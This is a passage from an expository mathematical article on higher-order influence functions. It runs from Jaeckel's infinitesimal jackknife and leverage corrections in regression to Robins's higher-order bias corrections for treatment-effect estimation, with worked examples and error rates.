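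If the density is zero over an interval around the centre, the minimum is no longer even isolated. Suppose half the probability lies below $-1$ and half above 1. Every point between $-1$ and 1 is then a median, and an arbitrarily small share of extra mass on the right forces the median to 1 or beyond.

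## 1972 onward: removing data from a fitted model, and a series to any order

Von Mises expanded a statistic around the true distribution, which is unknown. If the expansion is around the observed sample instead, every term can be calculated. Jaeckel did this in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (1972), an internal memorandum at Bell Laboratories. His series describes how a statistic changes when one observation loses some or all of its weight.

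### The infinitesimal jackknife

The ordinary jackknife leaves out one observation, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this for every observation in the sample. The spread of the results gives an estimate of the statistic's variance, and their average shift gives an estimate of its bias. Jaeckel treated leaving out an observation as giving it a weight of zero. He then lowered the weight by only a small amount $\epsilon$ and let $\epsilon$ shrink. If every weight starts at $1/n$, lowering the $i$-th one changes the statistic by

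$$-\epsilon D_i + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}D_{ii} - \cdots,$$

where $D_i$ and $D_{ii}$ are the first and second derivatives with respect to that weight. $D_i$ is the height of Hampel's influence curve at observation $i$, computed from the sample. Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ removes the observation completely.

The sum of the squared first-order effects of removal, $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i D_i^2$, estimates the variance of the statistic. The sum of the second-order effects, $\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_i D_{ii}$, estimates its bias. Jaeckel showed that under suitable conditions both agree with the ordinary jackknife in large samples.

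His example was the sample variance with divisor $n$. The second derivatives give an estimated bias of $-1/n$ times the sample variance, so correcting for it multiplies the sample variance by $1 + 1/n$. The exact factor is $n/(n-1) = 1 + 1/n + 1/n^2 + \cdots$. With ten observations, the uncorrected estimate averages 0.9 times the true variance, and the corrected one averages 0.99 times.

For the slope of a regression line, the first derivatives give a variance estimate that weights each squared residual by how far its observation lies from the centre. Unlike the textbook formula, this estimate does not assume that all observations are equally noisy. Jaeckel also suggested that higher derivatives might reduce the bias further and improve on the normal approximation to a statistic's distribution, but he left both questions open.

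### Leverage and the geometric series

For least squares, one can sum the whole series. Let the loss on example $i$ be $\frac12(y_i - x_i^\top\theta)^2$, let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $x_i^\top$, and let $e_i = y_i - x_i^\top\hat\theta$ be the residual, the gap between the observed value and the fitted one. The leverage of example $i$ is

$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i.$$

Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 20* (2015) explains leverage as the influence of an observation on its own fitted value. If $y_i$ rises by 1, the fitted value at that point rises by the leverage $h_i$. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the $y$ values. It is larger for points far from the centre of the predictors, and its average is the number of coefficients divided by $n$.

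Now lower the weight of example $i$ from 1 to $1-s$. The parameters move by some amount $\Delta$, and the gradient at the new minimum must be zero:

$$X^\top X\,\Delta + s\,x_i\,(e_i - x_i^\top\Delta) = 0.$$

The expression in brackets is the residual of example $i$ under the new fit. Multiplying the equation by $x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}$ shows that this new residual equals $e_i/(1-sh_i)$. Putting that back into the equation gives

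$$\Delta = -(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,e_i\,\frac{s}{1-sh_i} = -(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,e_i\left(s + s^2h_i + s^3h_i^2 + \cdots\right).$$

For complete removal, $s = 1$, so the true change is the first-order term divided by $1-h_i$, or equivalently multiplied by $1 + h_i + h_i^2 + \cdots$.

Removing a point lets the fit move away from it, so the point's residual grows by a fraction $h_i$. The first-order formula uses the original residual. The second term of the series adds the movement that corresponds to this growth, which increases the residual by another $h_i^2$ times its original size, and later terms repeat the correction.

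A line through the origin fitted to four points at $x=1$, $y=1$ and one point at $x=2$, $y=4$ has slope 1.5. The last point has residual 1 and leverage $h = 4/8 = 0.5$. Removing it lowers the slope to 1, a change of $-0.5$. The first-order prediction of this change is $-0.25$, two terms give $-0.375$, and three give $-0.4375$, or 50%, 75% and 87.5% of the true change. After $k$ terms the missing share is $h^k$, so at a leverage of 0.01 the first term misses 1% of the change, while at 0.9 it takes 22 terms to reach 90% of it.

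High leverage occurs in real data. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far the fitted coefficients move when one deletes a point, relative to the size of their confidence region. His measure, now known as Cook's distance, is

$$\frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i},$$

where $t_i$ is the residual divided by its standard error and $p$ is the number of coefficients. A point with a residual of only one standard error and a leverage of 0.9 moves the fit as far as a point with a residual of 5.2 standard errors and a leverage of 0.25.

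One of Cook's examples was a regression of employment on six economic variables for the years 1947 to 1962. The year with the largest standardised residual was 1956, but deleting 1951 changed the estimate most. Based on his figures, the leverage of 1951 is about 0.62, so the first-order term gives only about 38% of the effect of deleting it. With seven coefficients and sixteen observations, even the average leverage is 0.44.

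The formula fails when an observation's leverage is exactly 1. Suppose one coefficient applies to only one observation, such as the coefficient on an indicator for a category with one member. The model fits that observation perfectly, so its residual and every term of the series are zero. Yet once the observation is deleted, the remaining data don't determine the coefficient. Cook warned about this case, in which the remaining predictors no longer have full rank. The Hessian of the full loss is invertible, but the loss without that observation has a degenerate minimum.

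The effect of removing several points together depends on their joint leverage. Suppose two identical points each have a leverage of 0.4. Removing either one alone multiplies its first-order effect by $1/(1-0.4)$, or about 1.67. Removing both multiplies their combined first-order effect by $1/(1-0.8) = 5$, because neither remains to constrain the fit.

The third derivative of the squared loss is zero, so every term after the first comes from the change in the Hessian, as with the sample mean. Removing a point changes $X^\top X$ to $X^\top X - x_ix_i^\top$, and the series expansion of the new matrix's inverse contains every power of that change.

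### The general second-order term

For other losses, a further effect appears. Move the weights in a straight line from all ones to their new values $w$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and let $u_1, u_2, u_3,\dots$ be the successive derivatives of the minimiser at $t=0$. Then

$$\hat\theta(w) - \hat\theta = u_1 + \tfrac12u_2 + \tfrac16u_3 + \cdots$$

Write $\Delta g = \frac1n\sum_i(w_i-1)g_i$ for the change in the average gradient at the old parameters, and $\Delta H = H_w - H$ for the change in the Hessian there. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition once gives $Hu_1 + \Delta g = 0$, which is the influence function. Differentiating it a second time gives

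$$Hu_2 + 2\,\Delta H\,u_1 + \nabla^3L[u_1,u_1] = 0.$$

Here $\nabla^3L[u_1,u_1]$ is the vector that results from applying the array of third derivatives to $u_1$ twice. The product $\Delta H\,u_1$ appears twice because weights and parameters affect the gradient together. Reweighting changes the Hessian that acts on the parameter movement, and the movement changes the gradients of the reweighted examples. Solving for the second-order term of the series gives

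$$\tfrac12u_2 = -H^{-1}\Delta H\,u_1 \;-\; \tfrac12H^{-1}\nabla^3L[u_1,u_1].$$

The first part comes from the change in the Hessian when the data are reweighted. For least squares, it is exactly the term with one factor of $h$. The second part comes from the third derivative of the loss and corrects for the difference in curvature between the old minimum and the new one, which exists even with the weights held fixed.

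Suppose we fit a Poisson model, a standard model for counts, to ten counts that average 2, one of which is 11. The parameter $\theta$ is the logarithm of the average rate, and the loss for count $x_i$ is $\ell_i(\theta) = e^\theta - x_i\theta$. The minimiser is the logarithm of the sample mean. Removing the 11 lowers the mean from 2 to 1, so the fitted $\theta$ falls by $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

| Prediction | Change in $\theta$ | Share of the true change |
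|---|---|---|
| First-order term | $-0.450$ | 65% |
| Newton step | $-0.500$ | 72% |
| First- and second-order terms | $-0.596$ | 86% |
| First three terms | $-0.651$ | 94% |

The change in the Hessian contributes $-0.045$ to the second-order term, and the third derivative contributes $-0.101$. The Newton step leaves out the third derivative, so here it is less accurate than the second-order series. For least squares, the Newton step is exact and the second-order series is less accurate.

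### Later terms from one Hessian

Differentiating the zero-gradient condition a third time gives

$$Hu_3 + 3\,\nabla^3L[u_1,u_2] + \nabla^4L[u_1,u_1,u_1] + 3\,\Delta H\,u_2 + 3\,\Delta(\nabla^3L)[u_1,u_1] = 0,$$

where $\Delta(\nabla^3L)$ is the change in the third derivatives under reweighting. The unknown $u_3$ appears once, multiplied by $H$, and everything else involves only $u_1$ and $u_2$. Giordano and colleagues prove that this pattern continues at every order. One computes the lower-order derivatives, combines them into a vector, and solves a linear system with $H$ to get the next derivative. In each product, the subscripts of the $u$'s, plus one if the product contains a $\Delta$, add up to the order of the term.

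The matrix in these systems is always the Hessian of the original loss at the original parameters. A program can therefore factorise it once, which is the step that takes the most computation, and reuse the factors for every order and every new set of weights. The Newton step needs a new factorisation for each group of removed points because $H_w$ changes with the group. Rubinstein and Hopkins give this as the reason practitioners rarely use the Newton step at scale.

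The recursion uses higher derivatives only through their products with particular vectors. With 1,000 parameters, the array of third derivatives has a billion entries, but its product with these vectors has only 1,000. Forward-mode automatic differentiation, in which a program calculates derivatives as it evaluates a function, can calculate the product without storing the array, though the program must repeat the calculation for each new set of weights. For a large neural network, even the single factorisation takes too much computation.

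Higher-order series already existed for some models. *Model Selection in Kernel Based Regression using the Influence Function* (Debruyne, Hubert and Suykens, 2008) gives a recursion between the terms for kernel regression, a flexible method for fitting curves. It uses the recursion to approximate leave-one-out error, the average error on points left out of training. *Efficient Approximation of Cross-Validation for Kernel Methods using Bouligand Influence Function* (Liu, Jiang and Liao, 2014) takes a similar approach using a type of directional derivative. Giordano and colleagues extended the series to any sufficiently smooth loss and proved error bounds for finite samples, but ran no numerical experiments.

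*JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) constructs prediction intervals that remain valid when the test inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs. Its exact method retrains the model once for each training point, leaving that point out, and the resulting intervals have a guaranteed coverage rate at any sample size. A faster version uses the recursion to approximate the retrained models with the series. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of a large sample or a high order, and it depends on the regularity conditions.

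### The assumptions of the 2019 theorem

Giordano and colleagues impose the regularity conditions listed earlier throughout a region around the old and new minima, and not only at the fitted parameters. The region must contain a solution of the zero-gradient equation for every set of weights on the way, the points between these solutions and a small margin. Other local minima may exist elsewhere. For a series of order $k$, the theorem uses these constants:

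- The smallest eigenvalue of the original Hessian is at least $1/C$ throughout the region.
- $M_j$ bounds the $j$-th derivative of the average gradient there, for every $j$ up to $k+1$.
- Reweighting changes the average gradient by at most $\delta_0$, the Hessian by at most $\delta_1$, and so on up to the derivative of order $k+1$. The largest of these numbers is $\delta$.

A final condition ties the constants together:

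$$C\,\delta_1 + C^2M_2\,\delta_0 \le \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho < 1,$$

where $M_2$ bounds the third derivatives of the loss. The first piece limits how much curvature the reweighting removes directly. The second limits how much curvature changes because the minimum moves, which it does by at most $C\delta_0$. Together they keep the smallest eigenvalue of the reweighted Hessian above $(1-\rho)/C$ along the whole path. It follows that the region contains exactly one solution for each set of weights, and that this solution varies smoothly with the weights.

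For a line through the origin, the third derivative is zero and $C\delta_1$ equals the leverage of the removed point, so this condition requires a leverage below 1.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the count example, it must hold between $\theta = \log 2$ and $\theta = 0$, but the left side is 2.2. The theorem therefore does not cover removing the 11, although the series converges to the right answer.

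### How the error scales

The proof that the order-$k$ error is of size $\delta^{k+1}$ follows the recursion. The first derivative $u_1$ is at most a constant times $\delta$, because it is an inverse Hessian multiplied by a change in the gradient. Each product in the equation for $u_2$ contains two small factors, so $u_2$ is of size $\delta^2$, and in general $u_k$ is of size $\delta^k$. By Taylor's theorem, the derivative of order $k+1$ bounds the error of the series truncated at order $k$.

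The first-order error shrinks like $\delta^2$, which matters because predicting no change from the old parameters already gives an error of size $\delta$.

The size of $\delta$ depends on the data as well as on the number of points removed. Giordano and colleagues distinguish three cases for a single point:

- If one bound holds for the derivatives of every example, the order-$k$ error is of size $n^{-(k+1)}$ for every possible removal.
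- If the derivatives have finite average squares but no common bound, a few examples can have very large ones. The guarantee for the worst removal then weakens to $n^{-(k+1)/2}$.
- If one picks a fixed number of points at random from such data, the rate $n^{-(k+1)}$ returns with high probability, because the draw will probably miss the extreme examples.

With 10,000 examples, the first-order error bound for the worst removal is therefore of order $10^{-8}$ in the first case and $10^{-4}$ in the second, up to constants.

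For a group of $m$ points with bounded derivatives, the individual changes add up to a $\delta$ of at most a constant times $m/n$. The order-$k$ error is then of size $(m/n)^{k+1}$ if the group is small enough to meet the final condition. Removing 1% of the data gives errors of size $10^{-4}$ for the first-order series and $10^{-6}$ for the second-order one. Removing 10% gives $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-3}$, so the second-order term reduces this larger error by a factor of about 10 instead of 100.

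Choosing the group at random does not make $\delta$ much smaller. The gradients of random examples partly cancel because the gradients of the full data set add up to zero, but the Hessians add up to $nH$, so removing a random tenth of the data removes about a tenth of the total curvature.

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by refitting a model to random resamples of the data, changes nearly every weight at once. Giordano and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be of size $1/\sqrt n$ for well-behaved models but leave the proof for later. They do prove that the first-order series with bootstrap weights has the same covariance as the standard normal approximation. Any advantage of the bootstrap over that approximation must therefore come from the second- and higher-order terms, as Jaeckel had hinted in closing.

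The theorem describes what happens at a fixed order as $\delta$ shrinks. For a fixed change in the data, adding terms can make the prediction worse. In the count example, giving the 11 a weight of 4 instead of removing it raises the mean from 2 to 53/13, and so raises $\theta$ by 0.712. The first-order prediction is 1.350, two terms give 0.034, and three give 1.522. Later terms alternate in sign and keep growing. The loss still has a single minimum with positive curvature for every weight from 1 to 4, so a series can diverge even in a regular model if the change is large.

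The constants also grow with the number of parameters $d$. The array that $M_j$ bounds has $d^{\,j+1}$ entries, so Giordano and colleagues expect $M_j$ to grow like $d^{(j+1)/2}$. With 100 parameters, that is a factor of 1,000 for the third derivatives of the loss and 10,000 for the fourth. They call this dependence poor and trace it to the repeated use of a general inequality in their proof. The error may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem does not determine how the error depends on $d$.

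### Local conditions for the Newton step

In work first posted in December 2025, Rubinstein and Hopkins determine that dependence for one model. They start with the Newton step, which they trace to Daryl Pregibon's 1981 paper on logistic regression, and measure how far the influence function is from that step.

Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, lacks the global strong convexity that most earlier bounds assume. As the parameters grow, the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 and the curvature falls exponentially towards zero.

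Adding a penalty on large parameters restores a minimum curvature $\lambda$, but the old bounds grow like $1/\lambda^3$. The value of $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions is typically about $d/n$. Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that at this $\lambda$, even under favourable assumptions, the old bound for removing $m$ points is of size $m^2n/d^2$, so it gets worse as the data set grows, while the true error shrinks.

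Some earlier analyses asked for curvature only near the retrained parameters, or on the path towards them. Rubinstein and Hopkins object that nobody knows where those parameters are before retraining. The region in the 2019 theorem has the same drawback, because it must contain the new minimum. Their own conditions use the endpoint of the Newton step, which one can compute:

- Within some radius $r$ of the endpoint, the loss on the remaining data has a curvature of at least $1/C$.
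- Between the old parameters and the endpoint, the product of the Hessian and the step changes by at most $c$. This restricts the Hessian in one direction only.
- The product $cC$ is smaller than $r$.

Under these conditions, the loss on the remaining data has a local minimum within $cC$ of the endpoint. If the loss is convex, this minimum is the retrained model.

The proof first bounds the gradient at the endpoint. This gradient would be zero if the Hessian were constant, but the Hessian changes along the way, so a gradient of size up to $c$ remains. Moving a distance $a$ from the endpoint adds at least $a/C$ to the outward slope. Once $a$ is greater than $cC$, this exceeds the remaining gradient and the loss rises, so the minimum must lie within $cC$ of the endpoint.

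Unlike the 2019 theorem, this one covers the count example. The Newton step lowers $\theta$ by 0.5, and the three conditions hold with a radius of 0.58. The theorem therefore guarantees that the refitted value lies within 0.58 of the endpoint, and the actual distance is 0.19. There is no global bound because the curvature $e^\theta$ approaches zero as $\theta$ decreases.

To see how the errors scale, Rubinstein and Hopkins analyse logistic regression with independent, normally distributed features, where $m$ and $d$ are both much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Up to logarithmic factors, they find both upper and lower bounds of the following sizes:

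| Distance | Average over random groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained model | $md/n^2$ | $(m^2 + md)/n^2$ |
| Influence function to Newton step | $(m^{3/2}d^{1/2} + m^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ | $(m^2 + m^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

Leverage explains the second row for random groups. The gradient of one example has length about $\sqrt d$, so removing a random group moves the parameters by about $\sqrt{md}/n$. The influence function misses a fraction of this movement, about $d/n + m/n$. The first part, $d/n$, is a typical leverage and gives the term $m^{1/2}d^{3/2}/n^2$. The second, $m/n$, is the share of the total curvature lost with the group and gives $m^{3/2}d^{1/2}/n^2$.

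When the number of parameters $d$ is much larger than the number of removed points $m$, the influence function's error is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the Newton step's. For one removed point and 100 parameters, that is a factor of ten, up to constants and logarithms. Most of the first-order error then comes from the change in the Hessian and little from the third derivative, the reverse of the count example, which had a single parameter. When $m$ is much larger than $d$, both distances for the worst group are of size $m^2/n^2$, so these rates do not show an advantage for the Newton step.

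In Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiments with random removals, the Newton step was substantially more accurate than the influence function on simulated data and movie reviews. The simulation had 65,536 examples and 512 features. Since $512^2$ is four times the number of examples, the advantage extends beyond the range the theorem covers. Earlier experiments with groups also showed this advantage, which motivated rescaled influence functions, which add up the Newton steps for single points.

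The bounds are used in machine unlearning, where a company must delete a person's data from a trained model without retraining it. Methods with formal guarantees adjust the parameters by a Newton step or a similar approximation, then add enough random noise to hide the remaining error. The amount of noise depends on the proven bound, not the actual error, so a loose bound adds unnecessary noise and makes the model less accurate.

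The rates apply only to convex logistic regression with normally distributed features. For a loss with several minima, such as a neural network's, the general theorem still implies that a local minimum lies near the end of the Newton step if its conditions hold. It does not guarantee that retraining would reach that minimum.

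## 2004 onward: higher-order influence functions as a correction for bias

Besides predicting the effect of a change in the data, higher-order terms can bring an estimate closer to the true population value. James Robins of Harvard and his collaborators have worked since 2004 on a general theory of such corrections, which they call higher-order influence functions. The theory builds on von Mises's expansion and addresses a common problem in medicine and economics, where estimating a single number requires first estimating complicated functions.

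### A treatment effect and its nuisance functions

Suppose medical records show whether each patient took a drug ($A$, equal to 1 or 0), an outcome $Y$, and covariates $X$ such as age, weight and laboratory results. Patients who took the drug may have already been sicker, so a fair comparison has to adjust for $X$. The adjustment involves two unknown functions: $b(x)$, the average outcome among patients with covariates $x$, and $p(x)$, the share of those patients who took the drug. Statisticians call them nuisance functions because they are needed only to estimate the final number.

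A standard example of such a number is the expected conditional covariance,

$$T = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - b(X))(A - p(X))\big],$$

which measures how treatment and outcome vary together among patients with the same covariates. Dividing it by the expected conditional variance of $A$ gives an average treatment effect, provided that $X$ includes everything that affects both treatment and outcome. This average gives the most weight to patients whose treatment was hardest to predict.

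To estimate $T$, split the data in two. Use one part to fit $\hat b$ and $\hat p$ by any method, such as a random forest or a neural network. Then average the product of the two residuals over the $n$ patients in the other part:

$$\hat T_1 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (Y_i - \hat b(X_i))(A_i - \hat p(X_i)).$$

The first-order estimator equals the value of $T$ implied by the fitted functions plus the average of the estimated influence function. Estimators of this type, often called double machine learning, are now standard for treatment effects.

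Among patients with covariates $x$, the average product of residuals is the true conditional covariance plus $(b(x)-\hat b(x))(p(x)-\hat p(x))$. The bias of $\hat T_1$ for given $\hat b$ and $\hat p$ is therefore exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(b(X)-\hat b(X))(p(X)-\hat p(X))\big].$$

The bias is zero if either $\hat b$ or $\hat p$ is correct, a property known as double robustness. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is a product of two small errors. Suppose that half the patients took the drug and that $\hat b$ is too low by 0.1 everywhere. Averaging $A_i(Y_i-\hat b(X_i))$, which doesn't use $\hat p$, gives a bias of 0.05. If $\hat p$ is also too low by 0.1 everywhere, $\hat T_1$ has a bias of 0.01.

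Even a bias of 0.01 can be too large. With 10,000 patients and residual products with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is also 0.01. A nominal 95% confidence interval then contains the truth only about 83% of the time, because the bias shifts the interval by one standard error without widening it.

Whether the product shrinks faster than the standard error depends on how accurately $b$ and $p$ can be estimated from the data. Let $s$ be the number of derivatives a function has (possibly fractional), divided by the number of covariates. The best possible estimate of such a function has a typical error of $n^{-s/(2s+1)}$. If both functions are equally smooth, the product of their errors is smaller than $n^{-1/2}$ only when each error is smaller than $n^{-1/4}$, which requires $s > 1/2$. With ten covariates, both functions need more than five derivatives.

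### Estimating the bias from pairs

The correction is easiest to understand without covariates. Let $Y = A$, so that $T$ is the variance of $Y$, and let $m$ be a guess at the mean $\mu$. On average, $(Y_i - m)^2$ exceeds the variance by $(\mu-m)^2$. A single observation can't provide an unbiased estimate of this excess, but two independent observations can, because the expected value of $(Y_1-m)(Y_2-m)$ is $(\mu-m)^2$.

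For the observations 1, 2 and 6 and a guessed mean of 0, the average square is $41/3$. The products of different observations are 2, 6 and 12, which average $20/3$. Subtracting gives 7, the usual sample variance with divisor $n-1$. Any other guess at the mean gives the same answer.

Robins, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Higher order influence functions and minimax estimation of nonlinear functionals*, generalise this correction. Their influence function of order $m$ is a U-statistic, an average over all groups of $m$ different observations. It must have mean zero and finite variance, and reproduce the first $m$ derivatives of $T$ along every smooth path through the set of possible distributions. They construct the second-order part by holding the observation in the first-order influence function fixed, treating the resulting value as a new quantity to estimate, and finding its influence function.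 Repeating this step gives the third-order part, and so on.

If the initial estimate of the distribution has an error of size $r$, adding the influence function of order $m$ leaves a bias of size $r^{m+1}$. For a regular model with $k$ parameters, where $k$ is much smaller than $n$, $r$ is about $\sqrt{k/n}$. A first-order correction is enough if $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. With 10,000 observations and 1,000 parameters, the bias is about 0.1 at first order, 0.03 at second, 0.01 at third and 0.003 at fourth, up to constants. The standard error is about 0.01, so this model needs a fourth-order correction.

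### Why the second-order influence function may not exist

With the covariates restored, the bias is an average of $(b(x)-\hat b(x))(p(x)-\hat p(x))$ over $x$, so estimating it from pairs requires two patients with the same $x$. There are many such pairs if $X$ has only a few possible values, but none if $X$ is continuous.

One could divide the patients into $k$ equally likely bins and pair those in the same bin. Two random patients share a bin with probability $1/k$, so each matching pair gets a weight of $k$ to make up for the pairs that don't match. The average squared weight is $k^2 \times 1/k = k$. Exact matching requires infinitely many bins, which makes the variance infinite.

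Robins and colleagues prove that this obstacle is fundamental. A second-order influence function would need a weight function $K$ that recovers the value of any function at a single point by averaging:

$$r(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[K(x,X)\,r(X)\big] \quad\text{for every square-integrable } r.$$

Only the Dirac delta, an idealised spike that is zero everywhere except at $x$, does this. It isn't an ordinary function with a finite average square, so it can't give a U-statistic with finite variance. The expected conditional covariance therefore has a first-order influence function but no second-order one, unless the model restricts the distribution enough.

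Robins, Li and colleagues (2015) explain in *Higher Order Estimating Equations for High-dimensional Models* that even a smooth functional can have higher derivatives that no such kernel represents. Here the second derivative of $T$ exists, since it is the product in the bias formula, but no average over pairs of observations estimates it without bias and with finite variance. This failure is unrelated to a flat loss or a missing Hessian inverse.

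### Projection onto finitely many functions

The solution is to correct only part of the bias. Choose $k$ known functions of the covariates, such as polynomials, wavelets or indicators for the bins above, and collect them in a vector $z(x)$. Let $G = \mathbb{E}[z(X)z(X)^\top]$ be the matrix of their average products. The second-order correction is

$$\hat B_k = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}(Y_i-\hat b(X_i))\;z(X_i)^\top G^{-1}z(X_j)\;(A_j-\hat p(X_j)),$$

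and the corrected estimator is $\hat T_2 = \hat T_1 - \hat B_k$. The factor in the middle replaces the Dirac delta. For the bins, it is $k$ when both patients are in the same bin and zero otherwise.

The projection of a function onto the chosen functions is its best approximation by a weighted sum of them. If $G$ is known, the correction removes exactly the part of the bias that comes from the projections of $b-\hat b$ and $p-\hat p$. The remaining bias, called truncation bias, comes from the product of the two approximation errors. If the chosen functions approximate smooth functions as well as possible, the truncation bias is at most of size $k^{-(s_b+s_p)}$, where $s_b$ and $s_p$ are the values of $s$ for $b$ and $p$.

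More functions reduce the truncation bias but make the correction noisier. There are about $n^2$ pairs, each with an average square of about $k$, so the correction adds a variance of about $k/n^2$. While $k$ is below $n$, this is no larger than the $1/n$ that the first-order estimator already has. At $k = n$, the truncation bias is of size $n^{-(s_b+s_p)}$, which is smaller than $n^{-1/2}$ if

$$\frac{s_b+s_p}{2} > \frac14.$$

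Robins and colleagues prove that an error of size $n^{-1/2}$ is achievable whenever this condition holds and the density of the covariates has some positive smoothness. The threshold can't be improved, even if the density is known. With ten covariates, an average of just over 2.5 derivatives is enough, compared with more than five each for the first-order estimator. One function can also be rough if the other is smooth enough.

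The density matters because $G$ depends on it and usually has to be estimated. An error in $G$ leaves a further bias, which the third- and higher-order terms reduce. These terms come from the series for the inverse of a changed matrix, which also produces the powers of leverage in least squares. Here the difference between $G$ and its estimate replaces the change in the Hessian. Each new order estimates one more power of this difference by bringing in one more patient. The remaining estimation bias is the original product multiplied by the $(m-1)$th power of the relative error in the density.

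In one case that Robins and colleagues give, $s$ is 0.3 for both nuisance functions and 0.1 for the density. With ten covariates, this means three derivatives for each nuisance function and one for the density. They set $k = n^{5/6}$, or about 2,150 functions for 10,000 patients. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their formulas give these biases:

| Order of the estimator | Estimation bias | With 10,000 patients |
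|---|---|---|
| First | $n^{-0.375}$ | 0.032 |
| Second | $n^{-0.458}$ | 0.015 |
| Third | $n^{-0.542}$ | 0.007 |

The standard error is of size 0.01, and so is the truncation bias of the second- and third-order estimators. Only the third-order estimator has a total error of size $n^{-1/2}$. For a reliable confidence interval, the truncation bias should be smaller than the standard error. A slightly larger $k$ achieves this without increasing the order of the variance.

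Several formulas for the third-order term are equal when they contain an exact Dirac delta but differ once a projection replaces it. In the same example, one of them gives an error of $n^{-1/2}$ and another gives $n^{-0.477}$. To determine which formula to use, Robins and colleagues also replace the target $T$ with an approximation that depends on $k$ and has influence functions of every order, and then estimate this approximation.

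Below the threshold, no estimator reaches $n^{-1/2}$, but the correction still reduces the error. If $s$ is $1/8$ for both nuisance functions and the density is known, the best possible error is of order $n^{-1/3}$. Achieving this requires $k$ to be larger than $n$, so most of the variance now comes from the correction. With 10,000 patients, this error is about 0.05, while the bias of the first-order estimator is about 0.16, again up to constants.

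### Smoothness as the regularity condition

In Cramér's conditions for maximum likelihood, smoothness means that the log-likelihood has bounded derivatives with respect to the parameter. The expected conditional covariance satisfies any condition of that kind, because its bias is exactly a product of nuisance errors and so has no third derivative in those errors to bound. The bias can still be large if the errors being multiplied are large. A regular parameter has an estimation error of about $n^{-1/2}$, and squaring it gives a negligible $1/n$. But a function with $s = 0.3$ has an error of about $n^{-0.19}$, which is 0.18 for 10,000 patients, and its square is about three times the standard error.

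In the worst case, therefore, the smoothness of the unknown functions in the covariates determines whether the first-order term is enough. Robins and colleagues (2015) point out that in some models the first-order influence function has no bias from the nuisance functions, and that a particular fitting method may have smaller errors than the general analysis assumes.

Even with higher orders, the smoothness requirement isn't mild. With 100 covariates, it is an average of more than 25 derivatives. Robins and colleagues (2008) consider the assumptions needed for the $n^{-1/2}$ rate with high-dimensional covariates "so severe as to be substantively implausible". For this reason, they regard the slower rates as an important part of the theory.

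### Testing a first-order confidence interval

Statisticians can also use the second-order term to check whether a published first-order interval is trustworthy. Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2019), in *On nearly assumption-free tests of nominal confidence interval coverage for causal parameters*, use $\hat B_k$ to estimate part of the bias and compare it with the standard error of $\hat T_1$. The test requires the data and the fitted functions $\hat b$ and $\hat p$, but not the algorithm that produced those fits, and it assumes nothing about how smooth the true functions are.

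Their main simulation estimated the expected conditional variance of $A$, for which $b$ and $p$ are the same function. There were two covariates, and the true function was rough. They fitted it once by kernel regression on 5,000 observations, then computed the estimates on 100 further samples of 5,000 each. The table gives results for a known matrix $G$.

| Functions $k$ | Average bias | Standard deviation | Coverage of 90% interval |
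|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first order) | 0.229 | 0.016 | 0% |
| 256 | 0.103 | 0.011 | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.067 | 0.019 | 4% |
| 4,096 | 0.048 | 0.026 | 46% |

The bias of the first-order estimator was 14 times its standard deviation, and none of its 100 intervals contained the true value. The largest correction removed nearly four fifths of the bias and increased the standard deviation by a factor of 1.6, but it still did not produce a valid interval. In every sample, the test with 256 functions rejected the hypothesis that the first-order bias was below 1.5 standard errors.

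When they estimated $G$ from the data instead, coverage at 4,096 functions rose to 90%. That figure overstates the estimator's performance, because the estimated matrix made the correction too large, by 0.045 on average, and this error happened to cancel most of the remaining truncation bias. At the time, they had no theory for how this version of the estimator behaves.

The test can provide evidence against an interval's validity but cannot confirm it, because the functions in $z$ may miss most of the bias. No amount of data can rule this out without assumptions about smoothness or sparsity. Liu and colleagues accept this limitation and describe their position as a sceptic's.

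How much a rejection proves also depends on the target. For the conditional variance, the bias is an average square, so the part that the projection captures can't exceed the total, and detecting a large part proves that the total is large. For the conditional covariance, the captured and missed parts can have opposite signs. A rejection then proves that the interval is invalid only if one assumes that the two parts don't nearly cancel. Without this assumption, the test can still refute the usual justification for the interval, which multiplies the typical error of $\hat b$ by that of $\hat p$ and assumes that the product is small.

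### Variance, tuning and numerical stability

Higher-order estimators remain rare in practice. One objection is that they reduce bias but increase variance. When $k$ is well below $n$, this trade-off is favourable in large samples, because the corrections add little to the first-order variance. *Semiparametric Efficient Empirical Higher Order Influence Function Estimators* (2017) shows that the second- and third-order terms account for most of the added variance. When $k$ is above $n$, the intervals are indeed wider, but Robins and colleagues (2015) reply that the usual intervals can be both too narrow and in the wrong place if the smoothness assumptions fail.

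Another objection is that the best $k$ and the best order depend on smoothness that nobody knows. Above the threshold of $1/4$, Robins and colleagues (2008) partly address this by constructing a single estimator, with an order that grows with $n$, that attains the smallest possible large-sample variance without requiring the exact smoothness. Below the threshold, a valid interval requires assuming a limit on how rough the functions can be. They suggest reporting how the interval changes with this assumption, but leave open whether any mathematical measure of roughness matches what medical experts know. They also focus on rates and provide little about the constants, which can matter as much in samples of moderate size.

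Computation has been the most practical obstacle, because the original estimators require an estimate of the joint density of all the covariates, which is hard to obtain even in moderate dimensions. The 2017 method avoids this by estimating $G$ directly from a separate sample and inverting the estimate. The inversion becomes unstable when $k$ is close to the size of that sample, because the estimated matrix is then nearly singular.

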